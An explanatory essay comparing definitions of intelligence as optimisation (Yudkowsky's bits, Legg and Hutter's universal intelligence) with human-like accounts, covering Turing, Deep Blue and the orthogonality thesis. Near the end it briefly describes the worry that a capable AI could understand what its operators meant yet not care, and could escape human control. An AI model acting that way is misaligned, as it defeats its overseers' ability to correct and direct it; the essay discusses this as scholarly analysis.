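# Is intelligence best understood as optimisation or in human-like terms?

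## What is the disagreement about?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly describe intelligence in one of two ways. Some define it as the power to steer outcomes towards a goal, and a full account of that power need not mention people. Others treat it as a human category that includes conversation, humour and self-awareness, so a machine without those would not count as intelligent, however capable it was. The two sides expect different things of machines, and they disagree about whether our everyday understanding of minds helps in thinking about machines.

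Both descriptions appear in a short May 2015 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, concerning the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. One commenter observed that MIRI and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, treat even human intelligence as an "optimization engine". In this usage, an optimisation process is anything, with or without a mind, that reliably pushes outcomes into a small, highly ranked part of what was possible. The commenter found the idea strange but would accept it as a working hypothesis, provided somebody put the human features back at the end. Otherwise, the commenter thought, the result would be a device that does "weird alien stuff pretty efficiently" by an inscrutable logic, rather than a "conversation machine".

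The respondent asked why anyone should put the human-like terms back. People can model other people because natural selection favoured that ability, the respondent wrote, and this gives no reason to expect it to help with intelligence in the abstract. The respondent argued that we need terms precise enough to understand intelligence and to make it do what we value, adding that neural networks are inscrutable too, and that logic only feels inscrutable because our innate abilities suit social life rather than logic.

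### Three questions in one

The two commenters were partly answering different questions. There are three separate questions here: what intelligence is, which concepts help people reason about it, and how to build a machine that talks. A view on one implies little about the others.

Arguments over what intelligence is can quickly turn into arguments over words. In another LessWrong thread, a commenter called intelligence "a deeply anthropomorphic category" and objected to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis against the evidence. The commenter doubted that this could be thinking, since it just throws out ideas and keeps the survivors. An opponent answered that the brain also searches among hypotheses, but only among the few that prior knowledge makes promising. The commenter accepted this, but then said that intelligence is the narrowing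 and the search is something else. The opponent replied that narrowing is search, and was starting to suspect that they were arguing about definitions. That seems right for this part of the argument, since the two no longer disagreed about what a brain or a program does.

The choice of concepts is a more practical question. *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd, points out that the term "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations, which tempt people to reason about something non-human as if it had a human mind. The entry suggests that "a really powerful optimization process" may be a better term in some contexts. Somebody could take that advice without a settled view of what intelligence is, and somebody who fully accepts the optimisation account could still find human terms useful for a particular machine.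 In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recommend human terms for AI assistants, because a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and the assistant that users meet is one of them. All three work at Anthropic, a company that develops such assistants. The wiki entry concerns any powerful AI that might exist, whereas Marks and colleagues discuss one kind of machine with a known history, so both recommendations can be good.

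The first commenter worries that an optimiser will never produce anything able to converse unless someone restores the human features. This is a prediction about engineering, and the reply does not really address it. Even if our talent for reading people is a poor guide to intelligence in general, a machine that talks to people might still need something like that talent, because it has to deal with people, or it might manage without it. The evolutionary point doesn't settle which, so one could agree with the respondent about concepts and with the commenter about how to build such a machine.

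### Conversation or goals

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) makes the best-known proposal for judging a machine by its conversation. Alan Turing, a British mathematician, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and he dismissed the idea of answering it from the ordinary use of the words, which would amount to taking a Gallup poll. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Typing hides the players' bodies and voices, since Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70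 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing takes seriously the possibility that a machine could think without thinking like a human. He asks whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does", and he calls this objection to his imitation game a very strong one. He notes that a man who tried to pass as a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. His only answer is that the objection need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Success in the game is therefore much stronger evidence that a machine thinks than failure is that it doesn't. Turing chose conversation as the measure because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour, and he did not claim that every thinker must be able to converse.

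Intelligence can also be defined by how well an agent achieves goals, without reference to an interrogator. The roots of this idea are older than computing. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, cite the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described intelligence as the ability to solve a given problem by a variety of means. The most formal modern version is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones.

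Dietrich and colleagues criticise the human standard. They show that AI researchers have aimed at human-like intelligence since the field began but have seldom said what it is. Researchers often define it "by pointing", as whatever most humans have, which lumps the ability to solve problems together with the rest of human psychology. The complaint is serious, because nobody can tell whether a standard has been met if nobody can state it. But dropping the human standard does not by itself produce a good definition. Some people define general intelligence as the ability to compute anything computable, given enough resources, and Dietrich and colleagues observe that a laptop would then qualify.

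Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook sorts the field's aims by two distinctions. Researchers may care about thought or behaviour, and they may measure success against people or against rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing given what one knows.

| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reproduce the steps of human thought and check them against experiments on people | Reach correct conclusions by the rules of logic |
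| Acting | Pass for a person in conversation, as in Turing's game | Choose the action with the best expected outcome |

Russell and Norvig favour acting rationally. They argue that correct inference is only one way to act well, since pulling a hand off a hot stove by reflex works better than reasoning about it first. They add that rationality has an exact mathematical standard, whereas human behaviour is suited to one particular environment. They compare this to flight. Aeronautics textbooks don't set the goal of building machines that could fool pigeons, and engineers succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

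The comparison is a good one if we can recognise intelligence without asking how much it resembles a human's, as we can tell whether something flies without asking how much it resembles a bird. The commenter who balked at Solomonoff induction doubted that we can. When told that computers already outperform people at many tasks, the commenter replied that eagles do too, since they can fly, and that what matters is whether the tasks computers can do are closer to flying or to intelligence. The opponent answered that a machine able to solve every intellectual task a human can solve would have human-level intelligence. To somebody who counts humour and self-awareness as part of intelligence, that answer merely assumes that solving such tasks is enough.

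### Four senses of "human-like"

The word "humanly" in the table is too broad. A machine can resemble people in its output, concepts, inner process or motives, and it can resemble them in one of these ways but not in others.

Turing gives an example of human-like output in one of his specimen dialogues. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Both the delay and the mistake look human, but a programmer could produce them by instructing an ordinary calculator to wait and occasionally change a digit. The calculator would then give human-like output through a process nothing like ours.

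A program that sorts photographs could have concepts roughly like ours even if it cannot talk and arrived at them by a process no brain uses. For example, its internal representations might place a wolf near a fox and both far from a fire engine, much as people would.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, around 1960. They wanted it to think like a person in some detail, not just find correct solutions, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems. The program was meant to be human-like in this sense even though it could not hold a conversation.

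A machine could also be human-like in its motives. Dietrich and colleagues write that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. They do not find this in present systems, where they think the motivation belongs to the user or the trainer. On their view, when a biologist runs AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, the biologist wants to know a protein's shape, not the program. Conversely, a horse shares some of our motives but cannot converse. Motives have no obvious place in Russell and Norvig's table, because their rational agent pursues whatever objective its designers give it.

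*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical material it runs on. Similarity at one level does not guarantee similarity at the others. The paper also distinguishes "human-level" systems, which get as many answers right as people do, from "human-like" ones, which show the same pattern of errors and doubts and the same spread of opinion as people, even if their overall score is lower.

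A high score on a test of "human" abilities may be poor evidence of likeness to people even in output, the sense of likeness that is easiest to check. Ying and colleagues took thirty items from each of nine published tests of social and common-sense reasoning and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test that asks whether a remark is supportive or unsupportive, agreement was 45 per cent, where guessing would give 50, so a machine with a perfect score on that test would disagree with people more often than not.

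### How a language model is made

Both descriptions of intelligence partly fit the way developers make language models, the machines that now hold conversations. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, it receives text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole procedure for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and scientific papers.

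The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete, so it may follow a question with further questions. Developers therefore train it again on examples of instructions with good responses. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the text is now a dialogue. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes the result as a kind of story in which the user's request fills one turn and the model completes the next as a character, the Assistant, would. A consistent character like this is called a persona. Developers then refine the persona with comparisons between better and worse answers, often using a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

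The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and software checks the result. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, Verma (2026) writes that after pretraining, worked examples teach form, preference comparisons teach taste, and checked tasks teach judgement.

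For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion adjustable numbers, producing the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and the later stages took about nine. But the time spent on each stage is a poor measure of its importance. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, reports the finding that improvements in capability come increasingly from the later stages. The stages also don't divide cleanly into human text and machine practice. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and step-by-step reasoning into the base model's training, and used some machine-written worked examples afterwards.

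Still, the two kinds of training have different targets. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict text, most of which people wrote. When software checks a mathematics problem, it usually compares only the final answer, so working that no person would write down gets the same reward as a textbook solution with the same answer.

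## What does it mean to define intelligence as optimisation?

Defining intelligence as optimisation means judging a system by the outcomes it brings about, whatever method it uses. A checker that marks only the final answer to a mathematics problem does this for one kind of task. A general definition must cover every system and every goal, so it needs a common measure for things as different as a chess move and the design of a car. Yudkowsky uses the rarity of outcomes as good as the one achieved. Legg and Hutter use an agent's average success over all the environments that a computer could simulate.

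### Optimisation power in bits

*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses optimisation power to express how tiny a target a designer hits in a space of possibilities, and illustrates this with a Toyota Corolla. Almost any other arrangement of the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would not be a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do make a vehicle would be worse than the Corolla, for instance because the air conditioning would not work. A few would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target.

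To calculate it, rank all the possible outcomes by the preferences of the process in question. Count those that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a blind random choice would do at least as well. Minus the logarithm of that chance, to base 2, is the optimisation power in bits:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all possible outcomes)

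If a process achieves the fourth best of 1,024 possible outcomes, the share of outcomes at least that good is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the eighth power, this counts as 8 bits of optimisation. Someone picking outcomes at random would need 256 draws on average to do as well. Each further bit halves the share, and 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

A second ranking might put the same outcome 512th. Half of all outcomes are at least that good, so the outcome is now worth 1 bit, and someone choosing at random would need two draws on average to do as well. Only the ranking has changed, so a number of bits means little unless we also state the ranking used to calculate it.

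The calculation also needs a way to count outcomes, and real outcomes rarely form a neat list. *Measuring Optimization Power*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, calls for a measure of the size of any region of possibilities, which reduces to plain counting in simple cases. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes one option, which is to use each outcome's probability if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Under this measure, if the best outcome had an even chance of happening anyway, an agent that secures it scores only 1 bit, however many alternatives there were.

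High scores can also come from luck. A blind draw scores 8 bits or more once in 256 attempts, so a single such score proves little. But three in a row would happen by chance only about once in 17 million attempts. This is why the word "reliably" matters in the definition of an optimisation process.

### Whose preferences?

The ranking is supposed to be the process's own, and *Optimization* proposes inferring it from some of the process's behaviour, then using it to predict the rest. A person playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict its victory far more easily than its moves. By contrast, predicting where billiard balls will stop normally requires working through their collisions. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to say that a process optimises when knowing its goals helps more in predicting what will happen than knowing its exact internal state.

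The economist Robin Hanson objected that one could explain any behaviour as optimising something, unless one made narrow assumptions about which preferences are possible. He added that this didn't seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky answered that beliefs about preferences have to make some outcomes more surprising than others in advance, and that most things worth calling optimisers have preferences that stay stable for longer than we observe them. He later gave the example of a lottery that "wanted" six particular numbers to win on a particular day. That preference fits the draw perfectly, but it takes as long to state as the numbers and doesn't help predict the next draw.

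The answer works well for things with steady goals. It works less well where behaviour seems to cycle, as when one variant of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. No ranking of the variants fits such a cycle, and Yudkowsky accepts that it doesn't count as optimisation. But behaviour can seem to cycle even when preferences are consistent. A commenter gave the example of a prisoner offered food, water or a good book every few hours, who would not choose the same thing each time.

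Alex Flint, another writer on AI safety, tried to define an optimising system without presupposing an agent. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists his version and Yudkowsky's as two formal treatments of the same intuition, that optimisation pushes the world into a small set of states from any of a large number of starting states. A heated room with a thermostat fits this description because it ends up near 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or at 15. We can observe this without deciding whether the thermostat wants anything. The description also excludes a single lucky result, which doesn't show that other starting states would lead to the same outcome.

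In the post's own version, optimising a system means reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. Suppose a code uses one bit for one favoured state out of 1,024 and eleven bits for each of the others. Moving the system into the favoured state then saves ten bits. This description doesn't mention an agent, but the code takes the place of the preferences, because giving short names to different states would change what counts as optimisation.

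Definitions this broad cover even a marble in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it is released. Nobody thinks the marble or the bowl is intelligent, so a definition of intelligence has to require something more than optimisation.

### Why evolution counts as stupid

Yudkowsky adds two conditions to optimisation, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Cross-domain optimisation means reaching goals through very different parts of reality. He thinks this distinguishes people and natural selection from the narrow AI programs of 2008 and from animals other than primates. He also wanted creative shortcuts to count as intelligent. Lifting the opponent's queen off the board breaks the rules of chess, but similar moves outside games are often legal and clever.

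Optimisation power doesn't account for the resources a system uses. A commenter on *Optimization* noted that if time, trials and resources are unlimited, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries everything and keeps the best result. Yudkowsky's remedy is to measure efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He had heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory and processing power, but he thought these belonged in the divisor because they are resources the system uses.

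Evolution meets the first condition but not the second. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer in 2008 could build, so its optimisation power is enormous. But it took 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he thinks human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would produce far better designs. Evolution is therefore very powerful but, by human standards, stupid. The example separates what a process can achieve from how efficiently it uses its resources, a distinction that everyday talk about intelligence tends to blur.

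The division itself is harder to justify. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky calls it "handwaving" and gives a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Division gives both the same score, 40 bits per trillion calculations. But the second mind's target is smaller by a factor of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and the second mind hit it with only twice as many calculations. Yudkowsky thinks the second mind is probably much better designed.

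Hanson proposed borrowing the economist's production function, which describes how output changes with each input. Yudkowsky replied that this suits interchangeable goods whose prices a market has already set. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, a thinker's memories are not interchangeable, and someone has to value things before they can have prices. He conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. A single number could not then rank every pair of minds by intelligence, because one might do better with few resources and the other with many.

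Another commenter objected to measuring optimisation in bits because an easy task can score higher than a hard one. In the commenter's first example, a program must output ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task is hard and a few lines of code solve the first.

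Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because we see the solution at once and invent the short program without noticing. Somebody who could only submit random strings and hear "right" or "wrong" would find it the harder of the two. That is true, but it means that bits measure a task's difficulty for a blind guesser. For anything that can think, the difficulty depends on how easily it can find a method. Yudkowsky did say that the human notion of impressiveness has to be built on top of optimisation power. The commenter then asked for a worked example that produced a figure for intelligence, but did not get one in that discussion.

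### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part of the sentence mathematically.

An agent acts on an environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward after each action. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that an agent understands instructions, and animal trainers use food for the same reason. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices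 and changes its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores in all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which the definition caps at 1. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward stays within the cap. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

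The weighting rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. Since both rules fit the numbers seen so far, 10 is the better answer only because its rule is simpler. An agent that assumes simple rules will sometimes be wrong, but it will do well on average when simpler environments count for more.

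Averaging across environments also separates intelligence from luck. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and hands it over if the player says yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible player will say yes again, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots players who do. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but will do badly across many environments.

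Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It excels at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that tabulates which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it picks up at least some regularities in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score, but they suggest that our universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

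AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. At every step it considers all computable environments, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and the remaining calculation would be far too large anyway. Researchers can still use it as an ideal against which to compare real agents.

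Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The example counts against dividing by resources, which would rate the rat as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that, with resources left out, an exhaustive search on a big enough computer could rank as highly intelligent. Their measure does penalise wasted experience, because an agent that learns slowly misses reward in the meantime.

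### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so K is defined relative to a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and they differ roughly as programming languages do. Any of them can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter therefore call K "nearly independent" of the machine.

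Near independence is not enough to determine which agent ranks higher. In an example with only three environments, where K equals 2, 3 and 5, agent A is a specialist and agent B is moderately good at everything.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

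A's total is 0.25 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.275, and B's is 0.6 × 13/32, or about 0.244, so A is more intelligent. On another reference machine, the second environment has the two-bit description and the first needs three bits. A's total then falls to 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175, while B's stays at 0.244, so B is more intelligent. The ranking reverses even though the agents behave exactly as before and no environment's complexity has changed by more than one bit.

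Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. This bias matters more because simple environments dominate the sum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine an agent's score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

Hutter co-wrote the most damaging results. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It can't learn from experience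 that the penalty isn't real, because an agent that never departs from the policy can't distinguish this environment from a normal one. If the chosen policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

An AIXI built on a bad machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when another machine sets the weights. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest if a suitable machine sets them. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

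Bad starting assumptions do much less harm to prediction than to action. A system that only predicts sees what comes next whatever it guessed, so bad assumptions show up as errors, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. For prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for trained predictors, though its constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the translator.

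Defenders of the measure can say that the bad machines are contrived and that a natural machine would give sensible results. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, tested the idea by sampling random programs from one simple machine and using them as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine did not change the pattern. They describe this as a single data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that it was the first machine they tried.

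Nobody has said exactly what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but no stable ranking exists. Another idea is to require short translators to and from a standard machine, but the standard machine must still be chosen, and the requirement may not exclude the bad machines. If AIXI is to obey the policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine needs a translator of at most 10 bits to run the standard one. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that any class of machines suited to learning must at least exclude arbitrary weightings.

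Researchers could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the specific choice then matters little, but it concerns prediction, where the choice was always less harmful. A stricter rule, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes as normal practice in the mathematics of program length, is to count only results that hold for every machine. This would rule out every ranking of agents by intelligence. One agent outranks another on every machine only if it does at least as well in all environments and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals.

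So a universal intelligence score is relative to a reference machine, just as a number of bits is relative to a ranking. This is a minor problem for people comparing two agents for a particular purpose, since they can specify which environments matter to them and how much. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on a point of view. *Universal Intelligence* describes its definition as "in no way anthropocentric", and nothing in the formula requires an agent to resemble a person. But people still have to choose the reference machine, because the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

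### Is reasoning a kind of search?

Under both measures, intelligence means finding good options among many. This again raises the objection that reasoning narrows the options and so is not search. Counting in bits helps to show how much of the objection is right.

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each up or down, and only one of the 1,024 combinations opens it. Someone who tries them one by one will need about 512 attempts on average. Someone else examines the mechanism and works out that the first switch must be up, which eliminates half of the combinations and so gains one bit of information. After nine more such deductions, they can open the lock at the first attempt. Both people have found the one combination in 1,024 that works, so both have exercised 10 bits of optimisation power, but the second needed far fewer attempts.

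The objection therefore holds against optimisation power, which is the same for both people. It does not refute a definition that also includes efficiency, because narrowing the options makes a search more efficient. Yudkowsky compares two ways of improving a design when small changes lead smoothly towards better ones. Natural selection moves in small steps by trying neighbouring designs, whereas a human engineer can use the slope and its curvature to take larger ones. The engineer's reasoning is a better way of searching the same space.

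Counting bits doesn't explain how anyone sees that the first switch must be up. In such cases, Yudkowsky moves the search up a level, from solutions to the methods that find them. But a child who adds two long numbers column by column doesn't consider any wrong totals along the way. If there was a search, whoever invented the method did it centuries ago, so "search" is a poor description of what happens in the child's head.

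But neither measure is meant to describe how a system reaches its results. Apart from any penalty for the resources used, each would give the same score to a machine that reasons directly to an answer and to one that finds the same answer by trying everything. AIXI, the extreme case, considers every possibility and is uncomputable, so any machine that can be built has to narrow the options somehow. We cannot tell from a trained neural network's score whether it does this by searching.

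## Can something be intelligent without any human traits?

Yudkowsky offers three examples to answer anyone who accepts a definition of intelligence that never mentions people but doubts that anything unlike a person could meet it. The examples are natural selection, which produces designs without thinking; an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump; and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion by a method that no human player could use.

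### Optimisation without a mind

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2002 he thought he opposed anthropomorphic ideas of AI but was still looking to the brain for inspiration. After he put a draft chapter online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether he was keeping too close to the human design. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind was probably too difficult for engineers to build, because they would not understand it while building it. He later saw this as an excuse. He writes that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers when they don't understand flight, and that real understanding usually lets people rebuild something in almost any shape.

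At the time he was comparing only natural selection and human foresight, which he saw as opposites. Selection has to test every design in reality, whereas a person can reject a bad plan by imagining the result. The Outcome Pump gave him something to compare with both. It came from a science fiction story he was writing, about a physical effect that narrows the range of possible futures without thinking or evolving. If the effect guarantees an event, the chain of earlier events that led to it must happen too.

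If such a device guaranteed that you would win a lottery at odds of one in a million, you would happen to pass a shop, buy a ticket and pick the right numbers. The device would exercise about 20 bits of optimisation power, yet nothing in it would know what a lottery is or want you to win.

This was how Yudkowsky arrived at the general notion of an optimisation process. He thinks it is clearer than the usual talk of achieving goals, because the word "goal" makes people imagine an agent that wants something. They then ask whether the agent might reconsider its goal or realise that its programmers meant something else, and those questions make no sense for the Outcome Pump.

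Neither example is a clear case of intelligence, though. Natural selection does show that a process with no mind can produce intricate designs. One commenter objected that our ancestors had foresight and helped to shape us by their own choices, but this can hardly be true of bacteria. The bigger difficulty is that selection counts as stupid by Yudkowsky's own definition, because it wastes so much time and so many trials. The Outcome Pump is fictional, so it can show only that the idea of optimisation doesn't include the idea of a mind. To show that something without human traits can be intelligent, we need a real system that does well at tasks we thought required intelligence.

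### Deep Blue's human move

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, give an example of such a system in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. He said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination.

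On 10 February 1996 Kasparov played the first game of a match against an early version of Deep Blue. The computer sacrificed a pawn. He could see no forced way for it to win the pawn back, but the sacrifice broke up his pawns and opened the board. He later called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". It stunned him because he had thought a computer couldn't understand the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. He lost the game but won the match, by three wins to one, after he stopped giving the computer anything concrete to calculate towards. He decided that he had seen some signs of intelligence, but of an inflexible kind, and that he had a few years left. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat him in a six-game match.

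Deep Blue chose its moves by working through the possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, then scoring the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's history page *Deep Blue*. Yudkowsky and Soares give two billion, which seems to be a mistake. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) puts the speed of a single chip at 2 to 2.5 million. The formula did not have to recognise a promising sacrifice, because if the damage to Black's pawns led to a better position several moves later, a deep enough search would reach that position and count it in the sacrifice's favour.

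Yudkowsky and Soares accuse Kasparov of mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must be rigid and blind because it is a machine. He expected a chess machine to play like a person, but without the inspired moves. But inspired moves are mostly moves that tend to win, and Deep Blue searched for winning moves regardless of how they would strike a human. On their account, mechanomorphism and anthropomorphism share the assumption that a mind has to work like ours to work at all. People who anthropomorphise therefore conclude that a machine that works must be like us, while people who mechanomorphise conclude that a machine unlike us can't work.

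They also apply the charge to arguments for their own side. They think it is anthropomorphic to predict that AIs will resent unpaid work and take revenge. They think it is mechanomorphic to predict that an AI will wipe out humanity without noticing that nobody wanted this, like a runaway lawnmower. In their view, a capable enough AI would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it would not care.

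The charge is fair against what Kasparov said in 1989, when he argued only from the fact that a computer is a machine. It doesn't apply to someone who studies a particular program and finds something its method can't do. Kasparov did this himself in 1996, when he worked out the early Deep Blue's priorities and adjusted his play. He was also right that intuition helps. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, the best chess programs now combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and they play worse if either is missing.

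Deep Blue also had no wish to win. A rising human player who lost all ambition would play much worse, but Deep Blue's search did not depend on ambition. Its moves could strike an expert as human even though it worked differently from a person and lacked human motives. This is good evidence that a skill can exist without the human traits that support it in us. But people had supplied the rules and the scoring formula, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires breadth can accept all of this and still deny that Deep Blue was intelligent.

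### Can intelligence serve any goal?

If IBM's programmers had reversed the sign of Deep Blue's scoring formula, Deep Blue would have used the same search to look for ways to lose. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else.

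The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains that we like to expect wisdom and benevolence from intelligent agents because we think of intelligent people that way. But if intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, it doesn't guarantee any particular end. Bostrom also gives a reason why human examples may mislead us. In a passage that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes, he observes that members of an intelligent social species might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of those things for their own sake.

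This seems right as a claim about what is possible, provided that we keep the "more or less". A thermostat, for example, cannot have the goal of proving a theorem, because it has no way to represent one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds the claim of possibility reasonable but complains that people then use it as if it made hostile AI likely. The complaint is justified, because we cannot infer from the fact that a machine could have almost any goal which goals it will get from the methods that engineers actually use.

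### Two senses of "intelligence"

The standard argument that AI threatens human survival combines the orthogonality thesis with the prediction that machines will become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" means different things in these two premises. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in pursuit of whatever goal one has, while the prediction is about general intelligence, which covers all the relevant cognitive abilities of people. If the meanings differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

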